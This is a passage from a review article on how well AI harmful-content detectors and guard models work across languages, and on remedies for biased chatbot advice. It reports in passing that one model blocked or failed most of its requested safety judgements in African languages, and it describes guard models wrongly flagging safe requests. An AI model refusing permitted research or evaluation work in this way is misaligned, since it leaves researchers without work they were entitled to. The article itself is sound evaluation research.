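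Over-flagging harms the person who wrote the post, while missed abuse harms the person it attacks. A detector could wrongly remove an Egyptian man's joke but catch the abuse sent to an Egyptian woman, or the reverse, even though they speak the same language. The test sentences measure errors by language and can't show how often the same person suffers both.

The test is limited because its sentences are short, artificial and mostly made from templates, and the harmless ones are not exact counterparts of the hateful ones. The guard models were also used outside their intended task, and their broad safety policy may classify some sentences differently than a definition of hate speech would. This probably affects the overall error rates more than it affects the differences between languages, since the policy was the same for all eleven.

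Other limits could make the detectors look better than they are. HateCheck has been public for years, so some of its sentences may have been in the models' training data. None of the eleven languages is among the world's least resourced, so the gap might be wider for languages such as Tigrinya or Oromo.

The most important untested idea is the solution Sabadin and colleagues propose, a detector built to recognise acts such as asking a child for secrecy or demanding money. They predict that it would separate harmful from harmless messages well in every language it served, and that its performance would vary less between languages, but they didn't build one. It would still need to understand each language, and people would still have to decide which requests for secrecy count as harmful.

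All three authors have a stake in the answer. Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq, which develops detectors of this kind, Harding is a co-founder and its chief scientific officer, and Kingston is a senior adviser. They disclosed this, tested no Tuteliq product, and published their code and the detectors' answers so others can check the figures. The measurements of existing detectors are therefore easier to trust than the prediction that a different kind of detector would do better.

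## What detects or reduces more of these harms?

Detectors catch more abuse when they are trained on local text, follow a detailed written policy or are given background about a conversation. The gains can be large, but researchers often don't report how many harmless messages the improved detector flags. Remedies for biased advice are less reliable. Telling models to be fair narrowed the gaps between groups in many models, but made no difference in some tests and widened the gaps in one model.

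### Local data in Singapore

TWGuard, the Taiwanese guard model, improved greatly after training on about a thousand local examples. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, got a similar result with Singlish, a local variety of English that mixes in Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LIONGUARD 2*, trained a small detector on 26,207 texts, including 20,333 comments from Singaporean forums. The rest were texts from public English datasets and comments that a language model rewrote as chatbot requests.

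People affected by the abuse labelled the posts in the Uli dataset. Here, three language models did the labelling. The team picked them from six candidates because their labels came closest to those of six human annotators.

LionGuard 2 uses an OpenAI model to turn each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, which a classifier then uses to predict whether the text is harmful. The classifier takes up 3.2 megabytes and can be retrained in under two minutes. The Singapore government uses LionGuard 2 to check text going into and out of its AI services.

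Most of the improvement came from training on the local comments. The detector had an average F1 of 45.3 when trained only on the public English data, 80.3 when trained only on the local comments, and 81.5 when trained on both. Adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil comments made the detector worse, so the team left them out.

To compare detectors, the same group built a test called RabakBench, which Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lost in Localization*:

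1. They collected Singlish comments from web forums and rewrote some as chatbot requests.
2. They had two language models write more texts designed to fool five existing detectors, and a person removed the implausible ones. These make up 293 of the 1,341 texts.
3. The same three language models that labelled LionGuard 2's training data labelled each text by majority vote. Their agreement with human labels was between 0.68 and 0.72, where 0 is chance.
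4. Another model translated the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, using 20 translations per language that language professionals had approved as a guide.

On the Singlish texts, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 88.1. The next best system that Tan and colleagues tested, from Amazon, scored 69.6, but they didn't test the strongest general guard models. Chua and colleagues measured 81.7 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and 79.0 for Qwen3Guard on the Singlish texts, so LionGuard 2's lead over the better of these two is about 6 points.

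Even the 88.1 is hard to interpret, because 76.6% of RabakBench's texts are unsafe. A program that flagged every text would catch all the unsafe ones, and 76.6% of its flags would be correct, which gives an F1 of

2 × 100 × 76.6 / (100 + 76.6) ≈ 87

LionGuard 2 barely beats this in Singlish, and none of the 13 systems that Chua and colleagues tested reaches it on average across the four languages. I don't think LionGuard 2 flags everything, but we can't rule out heavy over-flagging from the F1 alone, and neither paper's main results include a separate rate for it. In an example from Chua and colleagues, most of the detectors treat "Jump down MRT track" as a sign of self-harm, although it is a common Singlish expression of frustration that mentions the city's railway.

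The comparison also favours LionGuard 2 because it was trained on labels from the same three models that labelled the test, and because the hardest texts were written to fool five detectors that included some of its competitors. A separate set of 391 cases from native speakers is more convincing. LionGuard 2 beat its nearest competitor on that set by 2.4 points in Chinese and 8.3 in Malay.

It performs less well on Tamil and some general English text. On the Tamil part of RabakBench, it scored 66.6, while Google's service scored 73.4. On a public English test set from OpenAI, it scored 70.5, compared with 82.2 for Llama Guard 3.

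### Cultural adaptation without local writers

Many countries don't have an agency like GovTech to collect and check local data. In *CultureGuard*, a project at the chipmaker NVIDIA, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to produce such data with hardly any human work. A language model picked out the examples in an English safety dataset that were tied to a particular culture, and another model rewrote them for each target culture. For India, it might turn a request for a joke about Jews into one about Sardars, a term for Sikh men.

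Four models then labelled each rewritten example, and the team kept it only if the majority label matched the original one. The team used Google Translate to put the examples into eight languages, then translated them back into English and discarded any whose safety label had changed. This left 386,661 examples, including the English ones.

A guard model trained on this data averaged 82.8 out of 100 on eight multilingual tests, compared with 63.9 for Llama Guard 3. But a version trained on plain translations averaged 81.7, so cultural adaptation added only about one point. The rest of the improvement probably came from the large amount of multilingual training data. Many of the test prompts are themselves translated from English, so the tests could understate the benefit of adaptation.

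The rewriting can change a festival, a food or the target of a joke, but it is done in English, so local idioms and spellings cause the same problems as in plain translation. GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average. Joshi and colleagues found that the model sometimes returned a text unchanged or altered it only superficially.

### AI-written requests checked by native speakers

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) also relied on AI-written text, but native speakers checked it at every stage. The dataset covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu.

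The language model Grok 3 first wrote scenarios in English for particular countries. In one, fraudsters pose as an aid agency for refugees in Goma, Democratic Republic of Congo. Three native speakers per language judged whether each scenario was plausible and culturally authentic. They approved nearly all, except in Wolof, where about 15% of the ratings were poor. Grok 3 then wrote two safe and two unsafe requests for each scenario. In the Goma scenario, a safe request asks how to register a charity, and an unsafe one asks for a fake fundraising email. Three native speakers labelled each request, and annotators corrected the machine translations.

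Specialised guard models did badly at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Azime and colleagues found that nearly half of them had an F1 of 53.1 or less, when random guessing would score about 50. Llama Guard and WildGuard erred mostly by missing unsafe requests, while the other guard models erred mostly by flagging safe ones. Many general-purpose language models did better, including a fairly small open one adapted to African languages, which scored 90.6.

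AfriGuard measures whether a detector understands Oromo or Wolof well enough to recognise an openly harmful request, more than whether it knows local insults like those in AfriHate. A request for a fake fundraising email, for example, states its purpose, and the native speakers agreed almost perfectly on which requests were unsafe.

Models did much worse at sorting the requests into ten kinds of harm, and none reached an F1 of 60. Their lowest scores were on "ethical and moral risk", which covers manipulation and deception that may be legal, and the best score in that category was 17. The low scores may be partly due to the labels, because annotators had to choose one category even when a manipulative request was also fraud.

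### When a garbled answer passes for a refusal

An AI model can seem safe in a language because it writes the language badly. Suppose someone asks for a fake fundraising email in Wolof and gets an unreadable answer. A test that checks only for harmful help would count this as a success. But the model may not have detected anything wrong with the request, and it may give an equally useless answer to someone who wants to register a real charity.

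Azime and colleagues found many such answers. They had GPT-5.6 Sol judge safety and language quality separately, and gave these accidental failures their own category. The table shows some of the scores, out of 100:

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
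| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

Without refusal training, better fluency could make a model more dangerous, because the model could then write a usable scam.

Training on AfriGuard's requests and model answers can improve both safety and language quality, but the effect can depend on the format. Training one small model adapted to African languages on plain pairs of requests and answers raised its safety score from 50.5 to 73.9 and its language quality score from 39.4 to 55.0. When the training answers also began with a safety label and a category, the scores instead fell to 38.5 and 19.1. Another small model improved with either format.

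Azime and colleagues also had difficulty finding a model that would do the judging. When they tried Claude Fable 5, 71% of its judgements on unsafe requests in African languages failed or were blocked, compared with almost none of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Human reviewers in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba agreed with at least 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements.

### Detectors with a written policy

A platform that can't retrain its detector may still be able to give it clearer rules. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, using 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They gave language models that can also read images short definitions of Bluesky's labels, either alone or with the reasons behind the policy, detailed enforcement rules, or both.

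The detailed rules improved F1 by up to 25% and roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged. With the short definitions, the models had flagged far more posts than human annotators did, so most of the improvement came from reducing over-flagging.

With the full policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 60 on a random sample of posts, compared with 22 for Bluesky's moderation. Gemini caught 67% of the unsafe posts, but only 55% of its flags were correct. Bluesky caught 12% and flagged no harmless posts. Only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts were unsafe, so a few posts could change these scores a lot.

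Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use for rudeness, intolerance and threats, so Majumdar and colleagues used the rules for the labels that software assigns. Those labels cover pornography, nudity, graphic images and self-harm, so the improvement may be weak evidence about detecting veiled insults. Two of the models also often disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable.

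Llama Guard didn't benefit from the policy, even though adjustable rules are supposed to be one of a guard model's main advantages. Its F1 on the random posts was 14, compared with 44 for the general-purpose model it was built from, and the full policy didn't close the gap.

Some guard models designed to take a written policy do better. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test, gpt-oss-safeguard scored an F1 of 85 on users' requests when given the relevant rule with each one, but it wrongly flagged 27% of the safe ones. On AI answers, the hardest part of the test, its F1 was 61. A real service would first have to work out which rule was relevant.

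### Background about the conversation

Telling a model what people are discussing can raise F1 by more than the 2 to 6 points that *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* reports from earlier studies. In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*, Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (2025) labelled 4,500 YouTube and TikTok comments in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian. They had four models classify each comment, first alone and then with a short description of the video it responded to. Adding the description raised F1 by between 7 and 11 points.

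The table shows how many of the 2,300 toxic comments each model missed, and how many of the 2,200 harmless ones it flagged:

| Model | Missed, comment only | Missed, with description | Flagged, comment only | Flagged, with description |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 811 | 480 | 332 | 467 |
| GPT-4.1 | 962 | 708 | 86 | 105 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 912 | 494 | 199 | 303 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,112 | 860 | 83 | 165 |

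GPT-4.1 looks like the best trade-off in this test, where it caught 254 more toxic comments and flagged only 19 more harmless ones. But half of the test comments were toxic. If only 500 of 10,000 comments were toxic, the same error rates would mean catching about 55 more toxic comments and flagging about 82 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged comments.

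These models are old, and newer ones may need the descriptions less. The two researchers wrote the descriptions by hand for just 15 videos, and they knew the videos when they labelled the comments. A platform would have to generate descriptions automatically, and worse descriptions would probably help less.

A description of a public video doesn't intrude on anyone's privacy, which makes this one of the cheaper kinds of context to use.

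### Telling a model to be fair

The easiest remedy to try for biased advice is a sentence in the model's instructions. Nair and colleagues tested "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" on their questions about starting salaries in India. In English, the average gap between identities shrank in seven of the nine models. Sarvam 105B's gap fell the most, from 46.8% to 34.9%, but was still very large. The gap hardly changed in DeepSeek V3.2 and grew in GLM 5.1. In Hinglish, only GLM 5.1 got worse.

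The test used average absolute gaps, so a model would seem less biased if the instruction made it give everyone a more standard figure, even if the same groups still got the lowest figures. Nair and colleagues tried the instruction only on starting salaries, so it may work differently for pay rises or freelance prices.

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), where the identity cue was an earlier conversation, a similar instruction cut the number of significant differences between groups from 13 to 1 on political questions but left it at 10 on government benefits and 12 on salaries. The instruction may have failed there because the models were reacting to what people had talked about and not to their identity as such, which an instruction about groups wouldn't address. The counts also don't show whether the remaining gaps shrank.

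*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two changes to the prompt in a hiring task, and neither worked. Most models rated women as more qualified than men but still recommended lower pay for them. A developer who checked only the ratings might conclude that the models favoured women.

A remedy could also work for one identity cue and fail for another. Tonneau and colleagues recommend auditing with several cues, and tests of remedies need to use several too.

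### A workflow for medical diagnosis

A more elaborate approach gives the model reference material so that it relies less on its own associations. Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)*, tested this on diagnosis. They took ten real emergency cases, changed only the patient's race, and asked five models for a ranked list of possible diagnoses, then measured how much the ranks of the most important diagnoses changed with race.

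DeepSeek V3 had the smallest differences, so the researchers built an agentic workflow around it, a chain of steps in which language models use tools. One step searched the web, and another looked up similar cases in a database of expert diagnoses. In the final list, the database results were supposed to count for 90% and the web results for 10%.

The average difference between races fell from 0.26 to 0.16 places in the ranking. But the workflow produced one statistically significant difference in 60 comparisons, while DeepSeek V3 alone had produced none. This is weak evidence of improvement because there was so little bias at the start and only ten cases.

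A more serious problem is that Xing and Gouliev don't state that they kept the ten test cases out of the database. If the workflow could look up the expert answer for each test case, it would give the same answer for every race, and we couldn't use the result to predict how it would treat a new patient. They also didn't check whether the diagnoses became more accurate, and a model can treat patients of every race the same and still misdiagnose them.

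### Removing identity cues

If a name or a label changes the advice, a service could delete it before passing the request to the model, but crude deletion can damage the question. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) replaced names and places with codes and compared five models' scores on standard tests. On average, every model did equally well or slightly better with the original text. In one question about a solar eclipse, the anonymisation software treated two of the bodies as places and replaced them with codes, so the question referred to the Moon and two unknown locations. Telling one of the models that the text was anonymised made no consistent difference.

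The losses were small on exam questions, but they could be larger for someone who needs tailored advice. A service that deleted every mention of health would stop a chatbot from lowering a salary figure because of a disability, but it would also hide a history of anorexia from a chatbot recommending a diet. In Kempermann and colleagues' tests, adding personal facts made advice safer for the most vulnerable users.

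It makes more sense to remove a detail only when it doesn't affect the right answer. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) does this by neutralising identity details that a question doesn't depend on. This substantially reduced bias without lowering answer quality. But it works only on identities that users state, not on identities hinted at by their writing style or earlier messages.

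Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, dealt with identity cues by changing the model instead of the text. In five models, they found an internal signal that correlated, by up to 0.87, with how much an identity cue shifted the recommendations. Removing the signal often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, and largely preserved the model's performance on general tests.

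However, the signals for different identities were hard to separate. Depending on the model and the identity, removing one signal could also disturb another in the same conversation. For example, if a pregnant woman asks about her salary and then about a new medicine, the model should ignore her gender in the first answer but consider her pregnancy in the second. An edit meant to remove the gender signal might also remove the pregnancy signal.

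Keeping all of a user's personal details can also do harm. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models omitted useful options more often when they had a profile of the user or information retrieved about them. Which options they omitted depended on the user's gender, age and physical health. This resembles the career advice that rarely mentioned company shares to women, and it suggests that a chatbot should use personal facts sparingly, even when the user has volunteered them.

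### What the law makes companies report

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. Majumdar and colleagues cite research on companies' disclosures under the Act as evidence that platforms increasingly rely on automation.

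The duty covers Maltese and Irish but not Arabic, Turkish or Hindi, although many people in Europe post in those languages. It also sets no minimum accuracy. Some differences between the 24 languages will be due to chance, so readers need to know how many posts each figure is based on.

The accuracy figures are for moderating posts, so they don't measure whether a chatbot advises men and women differently. The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing that problem for some uses. Xing and Gouliev explain that it requires providers of high-risk systems, which can include medical AI, to identify and reduce risks to people's fundamental rights.

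### Harms without a tested remedy

Nobody seems to have tested a remedy for advice that leaves things out. The fairness instructions were tested on salaries, benefits and political questions, not on whether women hear about company shares as often as men. A developer could test this with little effort by rerunning Born and colleagues' ranking task with and without a fairness instruction.

Harm from photos that are considered exposing under a social norm is further from a solution, because a detector can't determine from a written policy whether the woman in the photo consented. None of these experiments gave a model that kind of information.

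Video descriptions and better policies don't supply the facts missing in cases of grooming and coercive control either. Account information might help identify a stranger, but none of these experiments tested it. Nguyen and colleagues showed that models can recognise many signs of overreliance on companion chatbots, but researchers have yet to test what a chatbot should do after it recognises one.
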